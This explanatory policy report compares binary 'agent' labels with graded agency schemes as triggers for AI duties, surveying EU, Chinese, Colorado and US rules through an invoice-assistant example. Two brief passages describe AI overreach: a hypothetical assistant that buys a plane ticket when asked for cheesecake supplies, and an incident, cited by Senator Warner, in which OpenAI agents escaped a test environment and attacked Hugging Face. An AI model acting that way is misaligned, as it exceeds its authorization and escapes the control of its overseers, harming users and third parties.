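# Degrees of Agency or a Yes-or-No "Agent" Label as the Trigger for AI Obligations

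## What is an obligation trigger, and what does "agent" mean in one?

An obligation trigger is the fact about a system, its use or its maker that makes a legal duty apply. Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) need one because few people would impose the same duties on a spam filter and a program that spends a company's money. One possible trigger is agency, meaning whether, or how far, software pursues a goal by taking actions rather than only answering questions. A rule can treat agency as a binary label, so that the duties apply only if the system is an "agent". It can also use a graded scheme, in which duties increase with the degree of one or more properties, either smoothly or in tiers, with the same duties for every system in a tier.

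Both designs exist outside AI regulation, including in British tax law. A business must register for value added tax (VAT) once its taxable turnover over twelve months passes £90,000. It then has to add the tax to its sales, keep VAT records and file regular returns, so one more sale can take a shop from none of these duties to all of them. Income tax rises by degrees. In England the rate is 20% on earnings between £12,570 and £50,270 a year and 40% on the next band up. Someone whose salary goes from £50,270 to £50,271 pays 40p on the extra pound and the same as before on the rest.

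Both taxes, though, depend on an amount in pounds, either turnover or income, so a bookkeeper and a tax inspector who add up the same receipts should reach the same total. There is no such figure for "agent", and two honest people can look at the same software and disagree about whether it is one. A graded scheme has a similar problem, because its drafters have to specify what the degrees measure. One list has four dimensions: how strongly the system pursues an objective, how little instruction it needs, how directly it acts on the world, and how far ahead it plans.

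This report considers five duties. Registration means filing the system with a public authority, usually before it goes into use. Logging means keeping a step-by-step record of what the system did so that an investigator can reconstruct it later. Testing means producing evidence of how the system behaves, before release and perhaps at intervals afterwards. Human approval means that a person must approve certain actions before they happen, and incident reporting means telling the authority when the system has caused harm or come close to it. Each duty requires money or time, and human approval also removes some of the reason for automating.

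Some developers already recommend measures of this kind. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposes seven practices, including approval requirements, automatic monitoring and "attributability". It also lists open questions about each practice that need to be settled before the practice is codified. An obligation trigger is the condition that makes such practices mandatory, so the meaning of "agent" in a trigger helps determine which systems must follow them.

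### What people now call an AI agent

A language model alone takes in text and returns text. To make an agent, a developer puts ordinary software, called a harness, around the model and supplies a list of tools, such as a web search, a database query, or a function that sends email. The user states a goal. The model replies with a request to use one of the tools, the harness runs that tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model produces its next request based on the result. The cycle repeats until a stopping condition is met. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the common ones, including a final answer that requests no tool, an error, and a cap on the number of turns.

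The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (LLM stands for large language model). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had offered nearly the same wording at a developer conference in May 2025, though Willison complained that speakers there had used the word "agent" dozens of times before anyone defined it. He adds that an agent needs little extra to have memory, because the earlier steps of the conversation already serve as short-term memory and the most promising way to add long-term memory is to supply it as more tools.

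People who build these systems, then, roughly agree on what "agent" means, but their definition is very broad. The first code example in OpenAI's guide is a "weather agent" whose only tool fetches the weather, and it meets Willison's definition as well as a system that runs a company's purchasing does. A legislature that used the engineers' definition for a binary label would regulate the weather agent too.

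Willison also limits his claim to technical implementers. He had earlier gathered 211 definitions on Twitter and used one of Google's models to help sort them into 13 groups. He reports that people outside the field, who would include legislators, judges and most software buyers, still compare agents to travel agents or mean a replacement for an employee. The confusion predates the current boom. He quotes a 1994 survey in which the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge passed on a colleague's remark that the question "what is an agent?" is embarrassing for his field, much as "what is intelligence?" is for mainstream AI.

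### What the companies mean by it

OpenAI and Microsoft disagree about which systems count as agents. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and says that simple chatbots, single-turn language models and sentiment classifiers are not agents because the model does not control the course of the work. Microsoft's product page *AI agents that help run your business* describes a range from "simple prompt-and-response agents" to fully autonomous ones that complete whole workflows. If a law imposed obligations on agents without defining the word, a chatbot that answers one question at a time would be subject to all of them or none, depending on whether the court adopted Microsoft's usage or OpenAI's.

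Anthropic has used two definitions of "agent", and the difference between them matters for enforcement. In *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang distinguish workflows, in which code written in advance decides the order of the steps, from agents, in which the model directs the process and chooses the tools. They add that some of their customers use "agent" for both. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Anthropic's models, says there is "no agreed-upon definition" and uses a broader one, an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Many of Schluntz and Zhang's workflows would count as agents under that definition.

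The researchers made the change because they could not have used a definition based on the internal design of customers' software. Anthropic can see the individual requests that this software sends to its models, but little of how the software works inside. A regulator examining a product from outside has much the same difficulty, and usually has less data.

Other definitions add conditions. Google Cloud's *What is an AI agent?* includes reasoning, planning and memory. It distinguishes agents from "assistants", which may recommend actions while the user makes the decisions, but it also describes assistants as a type of agent, so the distinction does not clearly separate agents from other systems. A single company's wording can also vary with the audience. OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* adds planning and guardrails set by humans, but in October 2025 the company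 gave journalists a vaguer definition, a system that can do work independently on the user's behalf (Willison, 2025).

The meaning of "agentic" is also disputed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition of an AI system many governments draw on, published an expert group's report on the subject. The accompanying post, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, defines an "AI agent" as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy. It uses "agentic AI" more narrowly, generally for several coordinated agents that work on complex objectives over long periods with little supervision. Shavit and colleagues use "agentic AI system" for any system with a high degree of agenticness, whether it has one agent or several. A drafter who used "AI agent" and "agentic AI" interchangeably could therefore change who falls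 under the law.

Marketing does not explain all of this variety. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds it in academic work too, including two publications from the same year that describe quite different things. The paper collects explicit criteria for identifying an agent and uses them as a foundation for studying agenticness, the degree to which a system has the properties associated with being an agent. Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI also treat agenticness as a matter of degree, and say they see "no clear line" between agents and a system like GPT-4, then OpenAI's current model. But the two groups break agenticness into different components, so a graded scheme still leaves a smaller version of the same disagreement.

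### Developer, deployer and user

A trigger settles whether a duty exists. The rule must also say who bears it, and an AI product usually has several parties behind it. Shavit and colleagues distinguish three. The model developer trains the underlying model and so sets its broad abilities and behaviour. The system deployer builds and runs the product on top of it: the standing instructions, the connections to tools, the interface. The user starts a particular session and gives it a goal. (Statutes do not always follow this usage. In the European Union's AI Act, the "deployer" is the person or organisation that uses the system in the course of its work.)

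The roles can overlap. In the paper's example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI is the developer because it made the model. It is also a deployer because it runs the model and connects it to tools, such as one for running code. It shares the deployer role with the firm that designs the app and writes its email templates. The customer who asks for a meeting on Thursday is the user. If the app firm trains the model further on its own data, it may also take on part of the developer's role.

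The division matters a great deal for a trigger based on agency, because a system often becomes an agent partway down the chain. A developer may release a model that only produces text, and a deployer may then add the loop, the tools and the permission to act. The result is an agent under most of the definitions above, though the developer changed nothing and may not know about it. A duty to test would then fall either on a developer that never saw the finished system or on a deployer that cannot look inside the model.

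Shavit and colleagues give the example of an assistant that a user asks to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and that buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have declined to hand over purchasing power, and the airline could have required a human's consent, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues propose that at least one person or legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. They do not offer the roles of developer, deployer and user as a formula for dividing responsibility, and they note that the division may depend on context. For the same diagnostic system, more responsibility may fall on the doctor who uses it in a hospital, and more on the app's maker when consumers use it at home.

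### An invoice assistant in three versions

Suppose a software firm uses a large developer's language model to build an assistant that handles supplier invoices. The firm is the deployer, and the company that buys the assistant is the user. The assistant comes in three versions. Version A reads each invoice and drafts a payment, and a clerk in the company's accounts department sends every payment. Version B pays invoices under €500 by itself and asks the clerk about larger ones. Version C pays any invoice, follows up on disputes with suppliers and renegotiates payment terms over weeks.

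Companies already sell most of the capabilities in A, B and C. The closest to A is a Microsoft product that monitors a mailbox, extracts the data from each invoice, matches it to a known supplier and prepares a draft. It never posts an invoice without a person's approval, acts under its own user identity and records a timeline of every step, so it already does much of what a logging or approval duty would require, but Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* introduces it as an "autonomous AI-powered agent". Ramp's bill-payment software sits between A and B. It can turn drafts into bills automatically but does not bypass the customer's approvers, though for some eligible invoices it creates a virtual card for the exact amount and pays through the supplier's website on the due date with no manual step. Ramp also suggests that customers approve low-value, low-risk invoices automatically, which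 is B's rule without the €500 figure. Pactum sells the negotiating half of C. Its *Capture savings* advertises software that bargains with suppliers over payment terms, and gives the example of a supplier that moves from payment in 30 days to 75.

The definitions classify these three versions differently. All three are agents in Microsoft's usage, and probably under Anthropic's 2026 definition too, since even A has tools that write drafts into the accounting system. Under the distinction in *Building effective agents*, the answer depends on the code. A is a workflow if the firm wrote it as a fixed sequence (read, match, draft) and an agent if the firm let the model choose its own steps, though it cannot move money in either case. Whether A meets OpenAI's test depends on how the task is defined, because A drafts payments without help but never pays an invoice.

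B is hard to classify for another reason. It handles a €600 invoice exactly as A does but acts alone on a €400 one. If it received a hundred €400 invoices in a day, it would pay out €40,000 without anyone checking. Registration and testing apply to a whole product, so a firm cannot register B as an agent only for small payments.

Nearly everyone would call C an agent, but that does not settle whether A and B are agents. C differs from A in several ways at once: it spends money, nobody checks each step, it can choose its methods, and its work runs for weeks. B shares only some of these features. If a law attached the five duties to "AI agents", the firm would have to know whether the term covered C alone, B and C, or all three.

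## Where do today's rules use the word "agent" as a trigger?

The European Union's AI Act and Colorado's new statute on automated decisions are binding laws that can apply to agents, but neither has a category for them, so the firm does not have to decide whether its assistant is an agent under either law. A Chinese government policy document defines "agent" and sorts agents into tiers by where people use them. In the United States the word appears mainly in bills. Two of those bills use such different tests that one could cover version A of the invoice assistant but not C, and the other C but not A.

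### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to "AI systems" and to "general-purpose AI models", which deployers can build into many products. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition does not mention agents. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, from the European Commission's help desk, states that agents are "not a separate category" and that the Act's existing definitions are wide enough to cover them. It describes only the typical case, in which an agent contains at least one general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system because it usually has an interface.

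In guidelines of February 2025, the Commission split the Article 3(1) definition into seven elements: the system runs on machines, has some autonomy, may adapt after release, has explicit or implicit objectives, infers, produces outputs, and can influence its environment. According to an article in The Legal 500, a guide to law firms, the guidelines are not binding and call for a case-by-case assessment of each system's architecture and function, and agents will often meet the definition. Whether a system meets it may also affect lawsuits. The article describes a draft Italian decree, which ministers approved at a preliminary reading in June 2026. If a firm breached its AI Act obligations, the decree would create a rebuttable presumption that the breach caused the victim's harm.

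Autonomy enters the Act in two ways. The first is as part of the yes-or-no scope test in Article 3(1). Recital 12 requires only some independence from human involvement, so despite the phrase "varying levels" in the definition, a system with a little autonomy is as much an AI system as one with a great deal. All three versions of the invoice assistant pass, even A, because it drafts payments without help.

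Annex XIII treats autonomy as a matter of degree. It lists the criteria the Commission uses to decide whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a designation that brings its developer extra duties. The Commission writes that a model's level of autonomy or its tool use can be "decisive", so a developer whose model can do more by itself has more reason to expect designation. The designation itself is still yes-or-no. Developers of designated models must consider autonomous capabilities and agentic use when they manage risks, and a Code of Practice explains how. Autonomy therefore also affects how much work the duty involves.

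This graded factor cannot separate A, B and C, because it applies to the model, and the firm may have built all three on the same one. They differ in their tools, the €500 limit and the permission to negotiate, all of which the deployer sets. The firm's own duties depend on other facts. Since 2 August 2026, the Act's transparency rules have applied to agents that are meant to interact with people or generate content. Version C has the clearest duty of the three because it writes to suppliers' staff. The heavier requirements, due in December 2027 and August 2028, apply to high-risk uses, which do not include paying suppliers.

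*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) argues that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice, because its duties suit a different kind of system. The accuracy requirement depends on outputs being correct or incorrect, but a negotiation over payment terms has no single correct result. The "stop button" requirement depends on someone being able to halt the system safely, but an agent may already have placed orders that nobody can undo. Developers of the underlying models must address misuse, while those who build agents on top of them face only general cybersecurity requirements. Although these problems are reasons for having duties specific to agents, the paper recommends technical standards and official guidance that deal with agents explicitly, rather than a new legal category. The Commission calls its position on agents preliminary.

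### China's Implementation Opinions

On 8 May 2026 China's internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates their definition of agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The newsletter Sinocism translates the same line as "autonomous capabilities for" all five. The Chinese word for "autonomous" appears once, before the list, and the two translations give different impressions of whether execution must be autonomous too. If paying is the relevant execution and must happen without a person, Version A is probably not an agent, because a clerk sends its payments. Versions B and C are agents on either reading,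 B at least for invoices under €500.

Point 11 of the Opinions does grade agents, but by "application scenarios and potential impacts". In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide which uses to permit, and to apply filing requirements, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk fields, such as daily entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. Invoice handling looks like office work, so C would probably fall in the same lower-risk tier as A, even though C spends money unchecked and A cannot spend any. The same software might move up a tier if a bank used it. Geopolitechs expects an ordinary office agent to need mainly user authorization, privacy protection, logging and company controls, and a financial risk-control agent to need far stricter filing, testing and auditing.

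Autonomy was nevertheless one of the regulators' reasons for acting. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official blamed agents' high autonomy and elevated permissions for risks such as privacy leaks, unauthorized actions and loss of control. Point 6 of the Opinions addresses autonomy by distinguishing decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorization, and those the agent may make itself. Users keep the final say over all of them.

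Point 6 classifies individual decisions, which suits version B better than any test of whole products. Paying a €400 invoice would be an autonomous decision and paying a €600 one would need authorization, so nobody would have to decide whether B as a whole is autonomous. The Opinions call for the boundaries to be defined but do not define them.

Judging by their wording, the Opinions appear to have limited legal force. *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, from the state news agency Xinhua (2026), called them "implementation guidelines". Many of the sentences are instructions to authorities to research, explore or improve something. The filing, testing and recall measures are to follow existing laws and standards, so a company could not work out from the Opinions alone what it must file. The Opinions are also meant to promote agents. They carry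 out a State Council policy that aims for more than 70% adoption of intelligent devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, which may help explain why office agents get light treatment.

### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado's governor signed *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly) on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces the state's earlier AI Act (Mayer Brown, *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The bill regulates "automated decision-making technology", which processes personal data and produces output that people use "to make, guide, or assist a decision" about an individual. Duties begin when the technology materially influences a "consequential decision", one that affects a consumer's access to, or terms for, education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government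 services. Influence is material if the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The definitions include no test of agency or autonomy.

A company that uses such technology must notify the consumer beforehand. If the decision goes against the consumer, the company has thirty days to explain the technology's role and must offer human review on request where that is commercially reasonable. It must also keep records for at least three years.

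None of this would apply to A, B or C when they pay ordinary suppliers. Even a freelance designer whose invoice C disputes for weeks would probably have no claim under the law, because its employment category covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. But if the firm adapted A to read job applications and recommend whom to interview, the law would apply, because the recommendations would affect who gets an interview even if a manager made every decision. The firm would then have notice and review duties for A, the least agentic version of the software, but none for C.

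The law excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarize, draft or route information for human review, so the adapted A could become exempt if it stopped recommending candidates and only summarized their applications. Having a human approve the decision does not exempt a system whose output still affects the result.

### Definitions in American bills

California's Senate Bill 1106, by Senator Christopher Cabaldon, would define "agentic artificial intelligence" in state law. To meet the definition in the June 2026 version, a system had to be able to pursue multistep or abstract objectives by breaking them into tasks or delegating them. It also had to be able to carry out actions, such as running code, making purchases or entering accounts that require a login, and to reach beyond its own network or shell (the command-line environment in which software runs). The bill excluded any system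 that could respond only to direct prompts and had neither network nor shell access.

*SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls this definition "neither simple nor broad". The committee's analyst reasoned that a definition should be simple because companies' liability can depend on whether a law covers them, and broad because later statutes can narrow a wide definition more easily than they can widen a narrow one.

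The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supported the bill on condition of changes, objected to requiring all three capabilities. A system that carried out tasks on its own and used outside services would not be covered unless it could also leave its network. The group noted that experts describe systems as showing the hallmarks of agency "to varying degrees". Its proposed wording joins the capabilities with "or", but applies only to systems with "multiple coordinated AI agents", so version C would not count if the firm built it as a single agent.

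Cabaldon's replacement defines an agentic system as one that can pursue multistep or abstract goals by dividing up the work itself, adjusts its behaviour "based on results rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", and can act in the world, for instance by making purchases. Leaving the network is now an example of acting in the world, not a separate requirement. (The committee's printed version breaks off at "operating outside its own", with no noun.) A system must still meet all three remaining conditions, and the label is still yes or no.

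Version C meets the new test. Version A does not if the firm wrote it as a fixed sequence of steps, and even if the model chooses the steps, A still needs a clerk's consent before any payment. Version B needs consent only for larger invoices. If its model plans its own steps, B would probably count as agentic as a whole, because the definition depends partly on what a system "can" do.

The bill would place no new duty on the firm. It would require California's Office of Emergency Services to consider agentic AI when it analyses threats to critical infrastructure, and the Department of Technology to include state agencies' agentic systems in an annual inventory. But legislators could later reuse the bill's definition of agentic AI to impose duties on companies. California's general definition of AI, which took effect in January 2025, appeared in thirteen code sections within eighteen months.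 The Senate passed the bill 39–0, and GovBuddy's *SB 1106* still listed it as before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in late August 2026. According to the Center for AI and Digital Policy, it would be the first state or federal law to define agentic AI.

The federal AI AGENT Act uses a different trigger, the user's permission. Senator Mark Warner released a draft on 29 June 2026 and, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. The June draft (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) defines a "custodial user agent" as a "software-based agent" that a user has "expressly authorized" to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf, in a transparent, limited and revocable way. A platform is large if it has more than 50 million monthly customers or subscribers in the United States. The draft does not define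 "software-based agent" further, so a simple script that downloads someone's messages could arguably qualify, as could an advanced AI system.

The provider of such an agent, including a person who runs one only for herself, would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, before the agent used a platform's interface. The agent would have to keep real-time records, act with reasonable care and avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense. In return, platforms would have to give registered agents access on fair terms. In Tech Policy Press, Ellen Goodman describes independent agents as a possible counterweight to the platforms, and she thinks the draft is meant to help them become one. Because the label brings a right of access as well as duties, some companies would want their software to count as an agent.

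Warner's office uses a different definition when it explains the bill to the public. Its one-page summary, *AI AGENT Act* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), describes an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment, acts "autonomously or according to preestablished rules or objectives", and makes decisions with little human oversight. The draft's legal definition includes neither autonomy nor oversight. The office's 21 July announcement (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) presents the bill as covering consumer-facing AI agents.

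Whether the draft's definition covers the invoice assistant depends on which accounts the software uses. If version A collects invoices from the company's account on an online marketplace with more than 50 million American customers, it could be a custodial user agent. If version C works entirely by email and bank transfer, it probably is not. When Warner introduced the bill, he cited an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Those agents would not have met the draft's definition, since no user of the site had authorized them to act there.

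Illinois bill HB 3021 dealt with consumers who might be misled by "a chatbot or AI agent", so a court would not have needed to decide which of the two a product was. The law firm Steptoe (2026) lists the bill as failed.

### How the instruments compare

The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer compared thirteen instruments on agentic AI, from binding laws to voluntary frameworks such as Singapore's. In his abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China's Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026), he suggests that shared words such as "autonomy" and "oversight" hide sharp differences in what the instruments do. None of the European, Chinese, Colorado and American texts above raises a company's duties step by step as its system's autonomy increases.

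Lawyers do propose such scales for private contracts. In *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), Mayer Brown suggests that customers set the level of human oversight separately for each workflow. An agent might act without prior approval, have a sample of its actions reviewed afterwards, work under a supervisor who can override it, or wait for approval before each action. The firm notes that one agent may have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. A contract for version B could therefore require review of a sample of payments under €500 and prior approval for the rest.

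| Instrument | Trigger | Binary or graded | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | Being an "AI system", which includes having some autonomy | Binary | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Systemic risk of a general-purpose model; autonomy and tool use are among the criteria | Graded factor, binary designation | Yes |
| China's Implementation Opinions | Being an "agent"; the tier then depends on use and potential impact | Binary definition, tiers by use | Policy guidance; the measures it describes depend on other rules |
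| Colorado SB 26-189 | Material influence on a consequential decision about a consumer | Binary | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 1106 | Being "agentic artificial intelligence" | Binary | Bill, in an Assembly committee in late August 2026; duties on state bodies only |
| Federal AI AGENT Act (June 2026 draft) | A user's express authorization to act on a large platform | Binary | No; introduced as S. 5051 in July 2026 |
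| Illinois HB 3021 | Potentially deceptive use of a "chatbot or AI agent" with consumers | Binary | No; failed |

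## Is there a real line between agents and other AI systems?

Researchers disagree about whether agents are a separate kind of software or ordinary software with more of certain properties. If they are a separate kind, a legislature that wants a binary label only has to describe the existing boundary. If they differ only in degree, it has to choose a boundary and justify it on other grounds.

### The case for a continuum

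One argument against a real line is that the properties people associate with agency come in degrees. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. It treats agency as a matter of degree rather than as binary, so a system has more agency the more of these properties it has, particularly in combination. Its example is a literature review. A user with a search engine types the queries, reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the document, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. Other products could fall between the two, such as one that proposes queries or one that picks papers but lets the user remove some, and it is hard to say which would be the first agent.

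The properties also vary independently. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they never leave the factory and affect only the product they make. Chan and colleagues conclude that such robots are autonomous "but do not have agency". That conclusion is oddly categorical, since they decline to treat agency as binary, but the example does support their view that autonomy alone is not enough for agency.

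Developers also tend to add these properties a few at a time. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues wrote that no clear line separated agents from GPT-4, and noted that developers were already attaching tools to language models. Code execution helped a model work independently, and web browsing helped it adapt. The researchers expected progress on every dimension to continue. Products now fall across much of the range, as the invoice software on sale today illustrates.

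Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, in the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, uses the word "agent" for anything that people can regard as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. They add that the notion is meant as a tool for analysing systems, not for sorting everything into agents and non-agents. Even a pocket calculator could count as an agent that decides to show "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but describing it that way would not help anyone understand calculators.

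*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) turns this remark into a general argument. Anyone who calls a system an agent has already made four choices: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which causal variables show whether it originates its own actions, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. The paper argues that two plausible choices can give opposite answers about the same system. For example, Version A of the invoice assistant never pays anyone if the system is the software alone, but it does pay invoices if the system includes the clerk who approves the drafts.

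This last premise supports a graded scheme less than it seems to. If the label "agent" depends on the observer's choices, so does a score of seven out of ten for agenticness. Chan and colleagues avoid a binary definition because different disciplines use the word differently, but that does not show that no boundary exists, since people can disagree about a word while one of them is right about the thing it names. The best evidence for a continuum is that real products have these properties in many different amounts.

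### The case for a line

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that agents differ in kind from language models alone, and reject the idea of a continuum between them. They compared eleven official, academic and corporate descriptions of agentic AI with the technical documentation of six developers. Many official texts, including the EU's AI Act, refer to "levels of autonomy", which Osmond and Jego call a fallacy. A language model alone makes a single pass from input to output. An engineer turns it into an agent by putting it in a loop that runs the functions it requests and returns the results. In their view, a state-of-the-art model that only writes text has "zero agency", while an older and smaller one in a loop with permission to change a database is "highly agentic".

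They think regulators who miss this difference regulate the wrong things. A scale of human involvement puts a chatbot and a system that calls outside services on one spectrum, and draws attention away from developers' decisions about which functions the model may call, which services it can reach, and how tightly the software confines it.

Osmond and Jego are right that adding the loop is a definite change, and an engineer with access to the code can check for it. But their own vocabulary includes degrees. "Highly agentic" implies that something could be slightly agentic. They complain that a definition limited to "Level 4 or 5" systems would exclude "Level 3" agents, and their proposed definition requires "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree. The yes-or-no view and the degrees view are less opposed than they sound. A sole trader who hires her first employee becomes an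 employer, which is a change in kind, but she has also gone from zero employees to one. Adding a loop could likewise create an agent, while much about it could still vary, including the number of steps, the tools and the permissions.

*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) proposes a line between agents and other programs. Franklin and Graesser point out that Russell and Norvig's definition makes every program an agent if input counts as sensing and output as acting. Their own definition is stricter. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program fails because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then waits for someone to call it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but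 one that corrects words as the user types might pass.

Franklin and Graesser wrote that only mathematical concepts have sharp edges and that their definition of an agent "must fail around the edges". They also thought the class it defined was too large to be useful until further properties, such as learning or mobility, narrowed it.

Three recent papers also look for a minimum condition for agency. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) classifies systems by how they process information rather than by how they behave, because two systems can behave alike for different reasons. Class I systems respond directly to input and have no memory. Class II systems have memory but fixed rules. In Class III systems, the system's own activity changes its rules, and only these systems can be agents. This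 condition is necessary but not sufficient, so it can rule out agency but cannot confirm it.

It is also unclear whether this test rules out today's AI agents. Osmond and Jego note that developers usually freeze a model's weights before release, and that what companies advertise as "learning" is mostly old text fed back to the model. If frozen weights mean fixed rules, version C of the invoice assistant is not an agent, even if it bargains with suppliers for weeks. If its growing record of past steps counts as a change in the rules, it may be one.

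*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires five elements for agency, including standing intent and feedback with revision, and calls this minimum "a floor, not a score". But it accepts elements that are present only as "partial structures", so someone still has to judge how complete each element must be.

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, separates agents from other software but also holds that agents differ greatly from one another. To count as an agent, a system must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps that adapt to circumstances, and keep track of the state of its environment between interactions. Systems that meet all three requirements still vary along five dimensions.

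### Four test cases

Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat meets their definition of an agent, because it senses the temperature, changes it, and so affects what it senses next. Kagan and colleagues exclude thermostats, although they list on/off thermostats under Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, under Class II. Osmond and Jego also exclude them, because a thermostat's loop contains no model that chooses function calls. On Chan and colleagues' dimensions, a thermostat would score high for directness, since nobody approves each temperature change, and close to zero for underspecification and planning. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses a similar scale and ranks a language model above a thermostat, because the model keeps track of a session and has learned associations between prompts and responses. On that scale, even a model that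 only writes text has some agency, whereas Osmond and Jego would give it none.

Shavit and colleagues mention Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, as an earlier generation of agentic system. A chess engine pursues one objective, looks many moves ahead, and needs no instructions about how to win. Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, however, whether it counts as an agent depends on how someone uses it. An engine that plays a whole game affects the positions it will face later, but the same engine, asked to analyse a single position, runs once and stops, like the payroll program. Chess engines are also an awkward example for supporters of a scale, because they would score high on goal-directedness and planning, but no regulator has a reason to make their owners keep logs or report incidents.

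**A chatbot with one search tool** has a model, a tool and probably a loop, so it is on the agent side of Osmond and Jego's line. It probably fails Bent's requirement of a lasting effect, because looking something up changes very little. Bent describes language models with tools as an edge case whose classification depends on the details, and notes that two systems with similar overall designs can end up on different sides. Ng, an AI researcher whom Bent quotes, thinks that prompting a model once is clearly not an agent and that a system which plans, uses tools and works through many steps clearly is, with a "gray zone" in between. This chatbot is in the gray zone. It hardly has a loop if its developer allows one search per question, but if the developer allows two, the model can use the first result to choose the second search.

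**A scripted workflow that calls a model.** Suppose the firm builds version B as a fixed sequence in which the model extracts the amount from each invoice and ordinary code pays it if the amount is below €500. Anthropic draws an "architectural distinction" between workflows like this one and agents, though it calls both "agentic systems". Under a test based on the loop, the script is not an agent, because the model never chooses the next step. Yet it can spend €40,000 in a day with nobody checking, while the search chatbot, which counts as an agent, cannot spend anything. Osmond and Jego elsewhere describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the function call. The script is autonomous on that description, so their two criteria give different answers here. Many products would not fit cleanly on either side anyway, because real systems often mix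 scripted steps with steps that the model chooses, as *Workflow vs. Agent* points out.

The loop is therefore a real difference between systems, but it does not match what most people want "agent" to mean or what a regulator would want to know about an invoice assistant. A scale describes all four systems better, though a high score may be unrelated to how dangerous a system is.

### Why a continuum does not rule out a legal line

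Even if agency comes in degrees, the law need not use degrees to decide which AI obligations apply. Maturity also comes in degrees, yet most countries set the age of majority at 18. Legislatures accept that some 17-year-olds would make better voters than some 30-year-olds, because the alternative is to have officials assess everyone's maturity.

Even if Osmond and Jego are right that the loop separates agents from other AI systems, a legislature need not use it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says the AI Act deliberately has no "agent" category. It regulates systems rather than "architectural patterns" so that legislators would not have to revise the definition each time engineers changed their designs.

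The best case for a binary label rests on three practical advantages. One is that a firm can find out before it launches a product whether it has to register it. A clear rule lets the firm's lawyer answer that question without hiring an assessor, and it also makes the answer clear to customers and insurers.

A binary label is easier to enforce than a graded one. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 products, 50 of which are hard to classify. Under a binary label, it has to examine those 50 closely and can deal with the rest quickly. If duties rise smoothly with agenticness, it needs an accurate score for all 1,000, because every difference in score changes what some firm owes. Tiers require less precision, but a scheme with five tiers creates four boundaries that firms can dispute. It also faces the same objection as a binary label, that systems just above and just below a boundary are nearly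 identical.

The remaining advantage of a rule that depends on one fact is equal treatment. An official who weighs several dimensions can be lenient with a familiar company and strict with a new one, and this may be hard to prove afterwards. A one-fact rule leaves less room for this, and a firm that suspects unfair treatment can at least check whether its competitors got the same answer.

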